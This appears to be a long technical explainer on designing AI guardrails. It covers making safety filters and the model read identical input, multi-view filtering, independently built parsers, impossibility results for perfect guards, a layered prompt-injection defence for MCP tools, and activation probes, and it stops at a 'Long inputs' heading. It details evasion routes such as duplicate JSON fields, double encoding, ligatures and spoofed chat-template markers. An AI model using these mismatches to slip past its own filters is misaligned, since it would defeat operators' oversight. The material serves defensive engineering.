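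According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (September 2026 version), if a developer switches on logging of model calls in Amazon's service, the log's input field always contains the unmodified request, even if a filter masked personal details before the model received it. This is useful for investigating a parsing fault, but names, addresses and passwords may remain in the log. AWS recommends a separate tool to mask them there.

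Keeping original requests can also harm an operator's relationship with its customers. Anthropic acknowledges this harm in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, where it says it requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can research jailbreaks and reduce the risk from them. An operator could reduce the privacy risk by encrypting the originals, limiting access to a few investigators and deleting them after a fixed period. Storing only a hash, a short code computed from the original, would protect privacy better, but investigators could then only confirm that someone had sent a file they already possessed, not recover an unknown one.

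A useful log also records whether each check finished. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the AI application testing tool Promptfoo, warns that a successful answer with no sign of a block does not prove that screening took place. It advises developers to track skipped and failed checks separately from clean results. If the furniture company recorded skipped, failed and clean checks all as "not blocked", it could not tell a day when its filters were offline from a day when no customer broke the rules.

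## Making the filters and the model read the same input

A service can remove much of the mismatch between its filters and its model by giving them the same text. In layout (c), called canonicalise-and-forward, the shared stage converts the request to canonical form once and sends only that form to every filter and to the target model.

### One request in two layouts

Suppose the furniture company's website sends each question to the assistant as JSON, a common text format made up of named fields. A faulty web form fills in the product field twice:

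{"question": "When does it go on sale?", "product": "oak desk", "product": "Café"}

The JSON standard advises against repeated names but doesn't forbid them, and some programs keep the first value while others keep the last. If the shared stage keeps the first and the software that runs the model keeps the last, the filters check a different value from the one the model reads.

| Step | Only the filters get the canonical form (layout b) | The filters and the model get it (layout c) |
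|---|---|---|
| The stage writes | product: oak desk | product: oak desk |
| The filters read | oak desk | oak desk |
| The model reads | Café | oak desk |
| The customer receives | possibly the secret release date | the date for the oak desk |

In layout (c), a customer who meant the Café table gets an answer to the wrong question, but the secret is safe.

The design works only if the stage writes a new request from the fields it has parsed. If it gives those fields to the filters but forwards the original bytes to the model, the system has layout (b) again. The same happens if an agent can open the original PDF in an upload folder after the filters have checked only its extracted text. The company can keep originals for investigations, as long as neither the model nor its tools can reach them.

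### The same problem in network security

Network intrusion detection systems copy a network's traffic and search it for signs of attack. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that these systems often can't determine how the computers they protect will interpret that traffic.

Data travels in packets, and a computer may discard a packet that the monitor accepts, for example because the packet's checksum (a number used to detect damage) is wrong. The monitor then reads extra text, which Ptacek and Newsham call insertion. If someone sends "Sofia" one letter per packet and adds an x in a packet with a wrong checksum, a monitor that doesn't verify checksums may read "Sofxia" while the computer reads "Sofia". Evasion is the opposite case, in which the monitor misses data that the computer accepts.

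Ptacek and Newsham wrote 27 tests and ran as many as they could on four popular commercial products. Most of the tests sent a known attack string to a test computer in different ways. All four products misread some of the traffic, and none correctly reassembled packets that arrived in fragments. In one product, the component that searched for attacks interpreted the same connection differently from the component that replayed sessions for administrators.

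Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed placing a normaliser in the path of the traffic so that the monitor and the receiving computers would get the same cleaned-up stream. If two packets contain different versions of the same part of a message, the normaliser can overwrite the later version with the first. Without a normaliser, the monitor would have to analyse every possible reading to be sure of including the one the computer uses, and four letters with two versions each already give 2⁴, or 16, possible words.

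Handley and colleagues were frank about the costs:

- Some legitimate functions stop working. Every packet has a limit on how many network devices may forward it, and the normaliser raises low limits so that packets reach their destination. This breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that uses low limits to map a route.
- The normaliser must store incomplete messages, and an attacker can fill its memory with fragments that never form a whole packet.
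- After a restart, the normaliser has no record of connections that are already open. One remedy is to disable an option that those connections would have agreed at the start, but this slows fast long-distance links.
- A normaliser can fail closed because all traffic passes through it, but an attacker may then be able to make it cut off legitimate users.

They identified 73 normalisations and implemented 54 of them. On a computer that cost less than $1,000, their program processed about 101,000 packets per second in memory, compared with 727,000 when it only copied them. They concluded that an optimised version could keep up with a link of 100 megabits per second in each direction.

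### Repairing a request or rejecting it

A stricter version of the design accepts a request only if it is already in canonical form. The stage computes N(x) and refuses the request if the result differs from x.

The strict version accepts a request x only if N(x) = x. This rules out collisions, because if two accepted requests x and y had the same canonical form, then x = N(x) = N(y) = y. It also makes some faults visible. The stage that silently deleted "<Café>" would now refuse the message, and customer complaints would probably lead an engineer to the cause. But comparing x with N(x) can't reveal a change that the stage should have made and didn't. For example, NFC leaves the ligature in "Soﬁa" unchanged, so a stage that applies NFC accepts that spelling as canonical.

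The strict version also needs N(N(x)) = N(x). Otherwise, a sender who submits the stage's own output may still get a refusal. Handley and colleagues tested their program for this by running its output through it again and checking that nothing changed.

Repairing text is usually easier on users than refusing it. A customer who pastes "Soﬁa" from a PDF may not know what a ligature is. If the stage would change 2% of messages, strict checking would refuse 20,000 out of every million. The company can avoid most of these refusals by normalising text in its app before sending it, so the server only has to check it. The server doesn't need to trust the app, because it will still refuse anything non-canonical that a modified app sends.

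Rejection is often safer than repair because a repair may require a guess. In the example with two product fields, nothing in the request shows which product the customer meant. Of Handley and colleagues' 24 rules for basic packet headers, 13 discard the packet and most of the others alter it. They cleared one reserved bit rather than discard packets that set it, so that connections would continue if the bit later acquired a meaning. They noted a similar risk with firewalls, some of which might discard packets carrying newer congestion signals they did not recognise. A strict AI service could likewise refuse every request from an updated app because of one new field.

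Rejection also produces better error reports. If the company silently repairs the duplicate field, for instance, the web form's developer may never learn about the fault. Internet engineers long followed Jon Postel's advice to be strict about what they send and tolerant about what they accept. Thomson (2018), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, says that such tolerance helps systems work together but can do harm in the long term. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) describes the advice's influence on generations of programmers and proposes a different rule: "Be definite about what you accept."

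A developer can see exactly what to fix from a rejection such as "the product field appears twice". An attacker can also learn one of the stage's format rules from it, but the company would probably publish that rule anyway.

It makes sense for most services to reject malformed structure, which programs generate and developers can correct, but to repair ordinary variations in what people type. A service that repairs text should still count its repairs by type, so that its engineers notice when one type suddenly becomes common.

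### Small, fully specified formats

Language-theoretic security offers a more general argument for strict input formats. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treat each format as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines. A program should check its input against that grammar and reject anything that doesn't fit.

They recommend simple grammars because an algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same inputs if both are regular or deterministic context-free. For more powerful classes of grammar, no algorithm can decide this in every case, so developers have no general way to prove that two parsers agree. Even one field that gives the length of another puts a format outside the two simple classes. PDF is worse still, partly because a PDF file can contain JavaScript.

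The furniture company could require every request to have exactly two fields, in a fixed order, with neither repeated and at most 2,000 characters of NFC text. Repeated fields are banned because two parsers can accept the same inputs and still interpret them differently, as in the example with two products. A safe format therefore has to define clearly which inputs it accepts and give each one a single meaning.

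All of this applies only to the structure around the customer's question, because the question itself is in ordinary language, for which nobody has a complete grammar.

### Tying a verdict to the text that was checked

A step after the filters may change the text they approved, even if the model is supposed to receive the same text. The sanitising guardrail in the Databricks gateway does this by design. The company can detect such changes with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short code. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 code.

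1. The shared stage writes the canonical request as one series of bytes, including each message's role and any attachments.
2. Each filter hashes the bytes it received and returns the hash with its verdict. It signs both, so that another program can't forge them.
3. Just before the model runs, a gate hashes the bytes that the model is about to receive.
4. The gate runs the model only if every required filter has approved that exact hash.

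If any step changes a single character after the check, the hashes won't match, and the gate can send the new version back to the filters.

The hash must cover the structure of the request as well as its words. If the company hashed only the text, a message would have the same hash whether it came from a customer or a member of staff. Joining fields without a separator causes a similar problem, because "side" followed by "tables" gives the same text as "sidetable" followed by "s". Recording the length of each field before hashing prevents this.

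A verdict should also include the version of the filter's policy and an expiry time. Otherwise, the gate might accept an approval issued before the company added a new product to its list of secrets.

A filter's approval covers only the text it has processed. If a classifier cuts a long contract off at 512 tokens, the hash of that fragment won't match the hash of the whole contract, and the gate won't run the model until it has verdicts for all the pieces. This exposes a truncation that might otherwise go unnoticed. A matching hash shows only that the filters and the model received the same bytes, not that a verdict is correct or that the normalisation stage parsed the original properly.

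### Tokenisers and chat templates

Before those bytes reach the model, a small program called a chat template joins the messages into one text and inserts markers to show who is speaking. The tokeniser then converts the result into numbers. Either step can again make the model's input differ from what the filters read.

A template may add the date or a description of each tool, and some services drop the oldest messages when a conversation becomes too long. If this happens after the filters have run, the model receives text they never checked. If a customer's message contains the same characters as one of the template's markers, a careless implementation could also turn them into a real marker and introduce a false change of speaker. The software should encode customers' text separately so that these characters remain ordinary text.

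Tokenisers can also lose information or split text in different ways. A filter's tokeniser may replace a rare character with an "unknown" token, while the target model's tokeniser preserves it. A tokeniser normally splits a given text the same way each time, but a service that accepts ready-made tokens could receive "Sofia" as a single token or as "So" followed by "fia", and the model might respond differently to each.

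The gate is therefore safest after the template and the tokeniser, where it can hash the final token sequence. Most filters can't read the target model's tokens, so the service converts them back to text for the filters to check. It can then tokenise that text again and refuse the request if the tokens differ from the original sequence, which would catch an unusual split of "Sofia".

A token hash is valid for only one tokeniser. If the service switches to a backup model with a different tokeniser, it must build and hash a new token sequence.

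Agents need further checks because they read new material as they work. A web page may change between the check and the moment the agent opens it, so the gate should hash the page's content rather than its address.

### Where identical input is not enough

Canonicalise-and-forward makes the whole service depend on the normalisation stage. A crash there can stop the service, and any damage the stage does to legitimate text reaches the model as well as the filters. An attacker who took control of the stage could try to send one text to the filters and another to the model, but the gate would detect this if it and the filters each compute their own hashes.

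The design also can't guarantee that two systems will interpret the same text the same way. Handley and colleagues give an example from network software, in which a sender marks the letter b in "robot" as urgent. Depending on its settings, the receiving program may read "robot" or "root". Both readings are legitimate, so the normaliser can't choose between them without knowing those settings.

How a language model interprets its input depends on what that model can understand. If the shared stage decodes the doubly encoded "Caf%25C3%25A9" only once, the filters and the model all receive "Caf%C3%A9". The rule against "Café" misses it, and a small classifier may too, but a capable model probably recognises the name, which the first decoding has made easier.

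The company could add more decoders, but they would cover only the encodings its engineers had thought of. The stage would have to normalise meaning as well as spelling to unify everything a capable model understands, including nicknames a customer has just invented.

### Two impossibility results

Two mathematical papers from 2026 set out limits on any guardrail, however many filters and normalisers it contains. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

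In a 2025 preprint, Vassilev treats a guardrail as a proof checker, which confirms a statement only when that statement has a valid proof. He first assumes that prompt length and computing power are unlimited. The proof concerns the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt the policy forbids.

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some of them.
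2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker confirms it.
3. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for its instructions. Storing n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
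4. The program would therefore print a prompt that no program of its length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

The argument in the preprint doesn't appear to establish the claim in NIST's announcement of the proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The statement the checker can't confirm is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. For example, a policy might forbid exactly those messages that contain the characters "Café". Infinitely many messages contain them, so the proof applies, yet a simple text search enforces the policy perfectly.

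Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited context window, but it uses the same statement about program length. In one of the two cases in that proof, the statement is false, so a checker that doesn't confirm it has made no mistake. He is more convincing when he observes that context windows are now too large for anyone to test every possible input. According to NIST, he recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a successful prompt.

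In the November preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a more precise result about a model's outputs. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output is forbidden.

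If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To classify a particular output, someone can try prompts and random seeds in a fixed order until the model produces that output, which must happen eventually under the assumption. The guard's verdict then classifies the output, so the policy is decidable.

A guard can always check whether an output contains a banned phrase, but no guard can correctly enforce a policy that judges programs by what they do when they run, unless the policy forbids all programs or none. Such a policy is undecidable, so every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails between an AI agent and a computer, and adds that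 no finite blacklist can block every member of an undecidable set of dangerous outputs.

The theorem also rules out a perfect normaliser for programs, one that gives two programs the same canonical form exactly when they behave the same way. Comparing a program's canonical form with that of a program that does nothing would show whether the first program ever does anything. That question is undecidable, so no algorithm can produce such a canonical form for every program.

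Amer and colleagues note that their theorem gives no minimum error rate for ordinary use, because infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. It also doesn't show that any particular service lacks an exact guard. Real services limit the length of their answers, so the forbidden outputs form a finite set and an exact guard exists in principle. That guarantee applies only when the policy is a fixed list of strings. They also cite Glukhov and colleagues, who showed that censorship of length-limited outputs can still fail if the recipient can decode a disguised message.

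The November preprint also gives a lower bound on the loss from determined attackers. Suppose they make a fraction α of requests and succeed with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least ασλ. If α is 0.1%, σ is 50% and λ is £10,000, the bound is £5 per request, however accurate the guard is on ordinary traffic. For rules that depend on an output's meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system never produce a forbidden output.

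## Giving the filters different readings of the input

A service can also give its filters several readings of each request, so that one mistake affects only some of them. It can run one filter on several versions of the text, or feed different filters from separately built parsers. In both designs, the model can still receive the original request, as in layout (b). Both raise more false alarms than a single reading.

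### One filter, several views

A view is one version of the input given to a filter. The furniture company could run its keyword rules on three views of each message:

1. The service keeps the original text as the first view.
2. It makes a cleaned view by deleting anything between angle brackets and applying NFKC.
3. It makes a decoded view by undoing any percent-encoding in the original.
4. The rules search every view for "Café" and "Sofia".
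5. The service blocks the message if the rules find either name in any view.

| Text in the message | Original view | Cleaned view | Decoded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café in angle brackets | Found | Missed | Found |
| Soﬁa, with the ligature | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Caf%C3%A9 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Soﬁa, with the ligature percent-encoded | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Each view makes up for a weakness in another, but all three miss the last spelling. Decoding brings back the ligature, which stays in the decoded view because that view doesn't apply NFKC. A fourth view that decodes first and then applies NFKC would catch it. The number of views grows quickly if the company tries to cover every combination of steps, because five optional steps give 2⁵, or 32, views.

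In *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of how one stage of a language-model system comes to trust the output of another, Schwarz (2025) recommends checking both the raw and the canonical text and logging every character that the normaliser drops or changes. The log can restore some of the information that a collision destroys. If the normaliser deletes "<Café>", the rules can still find the name by searching the log as they would any other view. These are design recommendations, and Schwarz says that Countermind, a fuller design along the same lines, still needs empirical evaluation.

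More views mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in each of four views. If it flags the same messages every time, the total stays at 1%. If the false alarms are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If each view raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages and any alarm causes a refusal, a million harmless messages would lead to 10,000 wrong refusals with one view and about 39,400 with four independent views. The total could reach 4%, but only if no message caused a false alarm in more than one view. With 32 independent views, about 28% of harmless messages would be refused.

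The real figure is often near the lower end, because many plain messages come out identical in every view. The service can then save computation by running the filter once and reusing the verdict. If 95% of messages are identical in every view and the views of the rest are independent, the total is about 1.15%. A lower-case view removes most of this saving because it changes nearly every message. If the four views were independent for all messages, the company could bring the total back to 1% by making the filter flag only 0.25% of harmless messages in each view, but the filter would then miss more harmful ones.

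### A defence that uses four views

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a standard way to connect language models to tools. The model reads each tool's description and results, and an attacker can hide instructions in either. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a defence they built themselves.

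CASCADE's rule engine normalises the input and undoes seven encodings, including Base64 and percent-encoding. It then produces four views (original, normalised, lower-case, and one with repeated characters shortened) and checks each against 93 patterns.

The paper documents these views only for the rule engine running alone. The full pipeline uses a different rule module and also has a semantic stage, which compares the input's meaning with 565 reference texts. A policy stage combines the results and allows the request, blocks it or refers it to a person, and a language model can review some of the referrals. Another filter is meant to check tool outputs, but the test data contained none, so the pipeline gave this filter the first 100 characters of the request instead.

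Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested three configurations on 3,479 malicious texts and 1,521 harmless ones. In the table, "stopped" means blocked or sent to a person.

| Configuration | Malicious texts stopped | Harmless texts stopped | Malicious texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 61.1% | 6.0% | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| Pipeline without model review | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
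| Pipeline with model review | 94.8% | 11.7% | 42.3% | 4.7% |

None of this shows how much the four views help, because no test removed any of them. Comparing the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the semantic stage either, because the rule module also changes between them. On its own, the pipeline's rule module would have flagged 52.7% of the harmless texts, and the later stages mostly corrected its false alarms.

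The paper has been corrected twice. The first version, from April 2026, gave the rule engine's results as those of the whole system and ranked the system against other published defences. The second version fixed the results and withdrew the ranking, but stated that the answer filter had never raised an alarm. The third version, after a check of the individual records, reported that this filter had blocked 27 requests. Of these, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The filter was meant to detect leaked credentials in answers, but words such as "password" in the questions triggered it.

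The audit also found a flaw in the test data. About two-thirds of the texts were other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, which differed between malicious and harmless texts. A rule that checked only the wrapper caught 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, which outperformed the 93 patterns. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline stopped 85.8% of the malicious ones and 21.1% of the harmless ones. These are the fairest figures in the paper, but they are still optimistic because the authors developed the system on the same data.

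### Separately built parsers

If a program extracts no text from a scanned letter, four views of its output will all be empty. Protecting against parsing errors requires a second parser that starts from the original bytes.

The faulty web form that fills in the product field twice, first with "oak desk" and then with "Café", shows how this works:

1. The service sends an exact copy of the request to two parsers that different teams have written.
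2. Parser A keeps the first value and reports a question about the oak desk.
3. Parser B keeps the last value and reports a question about the Café table.
4. Each parser passes its record to its own filters.
5. The service blocks the request if any filter flags it, and it also compares the two records.

If the keyword rules run only on parser A's record and only a threat classifier runs on parser B's, no filter finds the name, even though parser B read it correctly. The company should therefore run its most important filters on both records.

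Two parsers can also agree with each other but differ from the model's parser. If both keep the first value and the model's parser keeps the last, every filter reads "oak desk" and the comparison finds no difference. The best remedy is for one of the two to use the model's parsing code, with the same version and settings, so that at least one set of filters reads the fields as the model will.

In the earlier example, three filters behind one shared stage had a joint miss rate of 1.1%. If each filter had its own parser, just as faulty as that stage, and all the errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.13%. But software engineers have long studied whether separately written programs fail independently, and have mostly found that they don't.

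### Disagreement as an alarm

Comparing the two records can reveal a problem that no filter has flagged. Engineers have long used this idea in safety equipment. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself after a set delay if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. Both systems had a safe fallback, since the aircraft could land by backup procedures and a train could wait.

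A chat service can also refuse or delay a request, but parsers disagree about ordinary requests far more often than attackers send harmful ones. Suppose that the service receives one million requests and the parsers read 0.5% of them differently for harmless reasons. Ten attacks arrive as well, and the comparison catches all ten. The number of alerts is

1,000,000 × 0.005 + 10 = 5,010

Only 10 of the 5,010 alerts, or 0.2%, are attacks. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need 167 hours to review them all, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

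CASCADE had a heavier review load. Without model review, it referred 68.5% of all requests to a person. Most of the test texts were malicious, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer referrals, but the pipeline also referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or about 10%. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce roughly 100,000 referrals. The language-model reviewer reduced referrals to 38.6% of requests by blocking many outright. It ran on about a third of all requests and took around 2.5 seconds each time.

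Risk-based thresholds make the load more manageable. If a wrong refusal costs C, a successful attack costs L, and an alert has probability p of being an attack, blocking is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L)

If a wrong refusal costs £1 and an attack costs £1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. The proportion of alerts in the example that are attacks is above that, so the company should block them all, which costs £5,000 in wrong refusals and prevents £10,000 of damage. If an attack costs £100, the threshold rises to about 1%, and blocking them all would cost five times as much as it saves.

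The kind of disagreement also changes p. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 harmless disagreements concern who wrote a message or which tool to call, while the rest concern spacing or spelling. If eight of the ten attacks are of the first kind, about 14% of the 58 alerts in that group are attacks. The company can have a person review those 58 and check the rest automatically, for example by running a more sensitive filter on both readings. It shouldn't ignore the rest, because an attacker who learned the rule would design attacks to cause disagreements about spelling.

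Some disagreements are easier to find before launch. Schwarz recommends testing whether the safety filters' tokenisers agree with the production model's. Tokenisers with different vocabularies assign different token IDs to the same text, so a practical test encodes and decodes a string with each tokeniser and compares the decoded text. A filter tokeniser that turns "Café" into "café" fails the test if the model's tokeniser keeps the capital.

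This needs testing because chatbot services differ even in how they handle invisible characters. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), some services remove certain invisible characters, some lose them in the tokeniser, and others pass them on to the model. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes a large test that could be adapted for this purpose. It takes the control markers that structure a conversation, alters them in 16,415 ways, including changes of case, spacing and Unicode form, and checks whether the tokeniser treats the result as a real marker. With no defence, the tokeniser did so for 27.3% of the strings, while the paper's own tokeniser did so for none. An operator could run a similar set of strings through two tokenisers and compare the results.

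### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs. For every input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

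The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

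Some of the shared mistakes were simple. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Several people writing parsers could likewise forget to handle duplicate fields or empty attachments, because these are rare.

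Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small problem and did not claim that writing several versions was useless. Even so, Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and three of his former students objected strongly. They said that Knight and Leveson's student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. In the critics' own experiment, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

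In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they accepted that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They also said that counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Small, fully specified input formats remove ambiguity, but they likewise make separate parsers more alike.

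A later experiment is more persuasive than either side's arguments. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) studied 20 programs from four universities, written using a method close to the one at UCLA, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and it included John Kelly, one of the critics.

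### Shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail with probability

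average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate for filters that fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above that level.

Suppose that 99% of files are easy and each parser misreads 0.1% of them, while the other 1% are hard and each parser misreads half of those. Each parser then misreads about 0.6% of files overall. If their errors were independent, two parsers would both misread 0.0036% of files, but in this example they both misread 0.25%, about 70 times as many.

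With three filters that each miss 10% of the harmful inputs they read correctly, these parsers give the following joint miss rates:

| Arrangement | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| One shared parser | 0.70% |
| Three separate parsers, with hard and easy files | 0.27% |
| Three separate parsers, if their failures were independent | 0.12% |

Separate parsers still remove more than half of the joint misses, but the actual joint miss rate is more than twice what an operator would expect if they assumed the filters failed independently.

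Whether extra parsers help also depends on how the filters' verdicts are combined. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting, which can become less reliable as programs are added. If 60% of programs fail on a certain input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs fails on it 64.8% of the time. If any one filter can block a request, all three parsers would have to misread it for it to get through, which happens 21.6% of the time. Adding parsers under this second rule therefore always helps catch harmful requests, but it also causes more false alarms.

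Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used Knight and Leveson's data to measure the benefit of voting. On average, a majority vote of three programs failed 19 times less often than one program. If three programs had failed independently at the average rate, the vote would have failed about 480 times less often. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the simulated conditions.

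They mainly asked whether several ordinary programs are a better investment than one very good one. The gain from using several programs tended to grow as the programs became more reliable in Knight and Leveson's data, but tended to shrink in the NASA data. They concluded that nobody can assume several versions will be the better use of money. A company with a limited budget may therefore do better to improve one parser than to write two mediocre ones, at least for ordinary traffic. A second parser also helps against attackers, because a fault in one parser no longer misleads every filter.

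Making parsers deliberately different helps more than just keeping them separate. Littlewood and Miller (1989) show in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely, and that in theory programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half of all files are scanned and half are typed, and that parser A misreads 2% of scanned files and no others, while parser B misreads 2% of typed files and no others. Each parser misreads 1% of all files, but they never fail on the same file. So a company might pair a program that extracts the stored characters of a PDF with one that recognises text in a picture of the page, rather than buy two extractors of the same kind.

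Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot confirm independence when failures must be extremely rare. An AI service can usually tolerate far more failures than an aircraft can, so its operator can measure how often its filters fail together instead of assuming a rate.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing a program several times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made it much cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with many versions again. A company could have a model write five parsers in an afternoon. But the model may well forget the same cases each time, much as the students did, so the parsers may not be very different from one another.

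### Hidden sharing

Two products from different vendors, written in different programming languages, can still call the same library to normalise Unicode, extract text from a PDF or split text into tokens. An operator who buys both then has that library's faults in both products.

Filters can also share data, even when their code is separate. Programmers who write their own Unicode normalisers usually build them from the Unicode Consortium's tables, so an error in a table would affect every normaliser built from it. An operator who ran the Core Rule Set on both ModSecurity and Coraza would have two parsers, but a faulty rule would fail in both.

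Filters often share a tokeniser. A language model works properly only with the tokeniser it was trained with, so two filters built on the same open model need the same vocabulary, even if they run on different serving programs such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. The serving programs may also share the code that applies the vocabulary, which an operator has to check for the exact versions in use.

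The most direct check uses a list of every library in each product, with version numbers, known as a software bill of materials. A buyer can ask the vendor for one. The list should include data files and the libraries that other libraries call, because two PDF tools may rely on the same decoder several levels down. Cloud services are harder to check because the buyer can't inspect the software and the vendor may change it without notice.

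Without such a list, an operator can compare how the products behave on unusual but harmless strings. If both turn the same rare character into the same wrong letter, they probably share code or data. Agreement on correct results is much weaker evidence of sharing, because well-written parsers should agree on those anyway.

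## Checking the model's internal state, answers and actions

A check that runs after the target model has read the input may not need its own copy of the request, because it can evaluate the model's internal state, answer or next action.

In layout (b), such a check can still work after a collision in the shared stage. If the model reveals the release date in reply to the question containing "<Café>", but never in reply to the harmless question that looks identical to the filters, its internal values and answers must differ between the two. A later check can in principle use either difference, although a particular check may miss it.

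### How a probe scores a request

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe only has to read them and do a small calculation.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe, which scores a prompt of n tokens as

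score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

Here x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w·x₁, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training on labelled prompts sets w and the constant b so that harmful prompts tend to score high. The probe flags a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each list has only three numbers and w is (2, −1, 0.5). A token with activations (1, 0, 2) scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and one with activations (0, 3, 2) scores 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. Their average is 0.5. If b is −1, the prompt scores −0.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero lets it through.

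The probe takes its input from the model's own computation, not from a separate text parser, so it depends on the same decoding, message structure and tokeniser as the model. It also needs very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

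A probe may also detect disguised content that text filters miss, because a model can represent different forms of the same content in similar ways. If it represents "Soﬁa" with a ligature much as it represents "Sofia", a probe will probably score them alike. *SafeNexus* (2026) extends this idea to images and audio. The study identified the neurons most important for safe behaviour in text, images and audio separately, then kept those common to all three. Switching them off made the models much more vulnerable to attacks in every format.

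An accurate probe can still depend on the wrong part of the input. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) warns that a probe may seem to use both an image and its caption while relying only on the caption. It recommends comparing the probe's results on the pair with those on the image alone and the text alone. An operator who wants a probe to catch what a failed scanner misses should run this test, because a probe that relies on typed words may miss a written threat in a picture of a letter.

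### Long inputs

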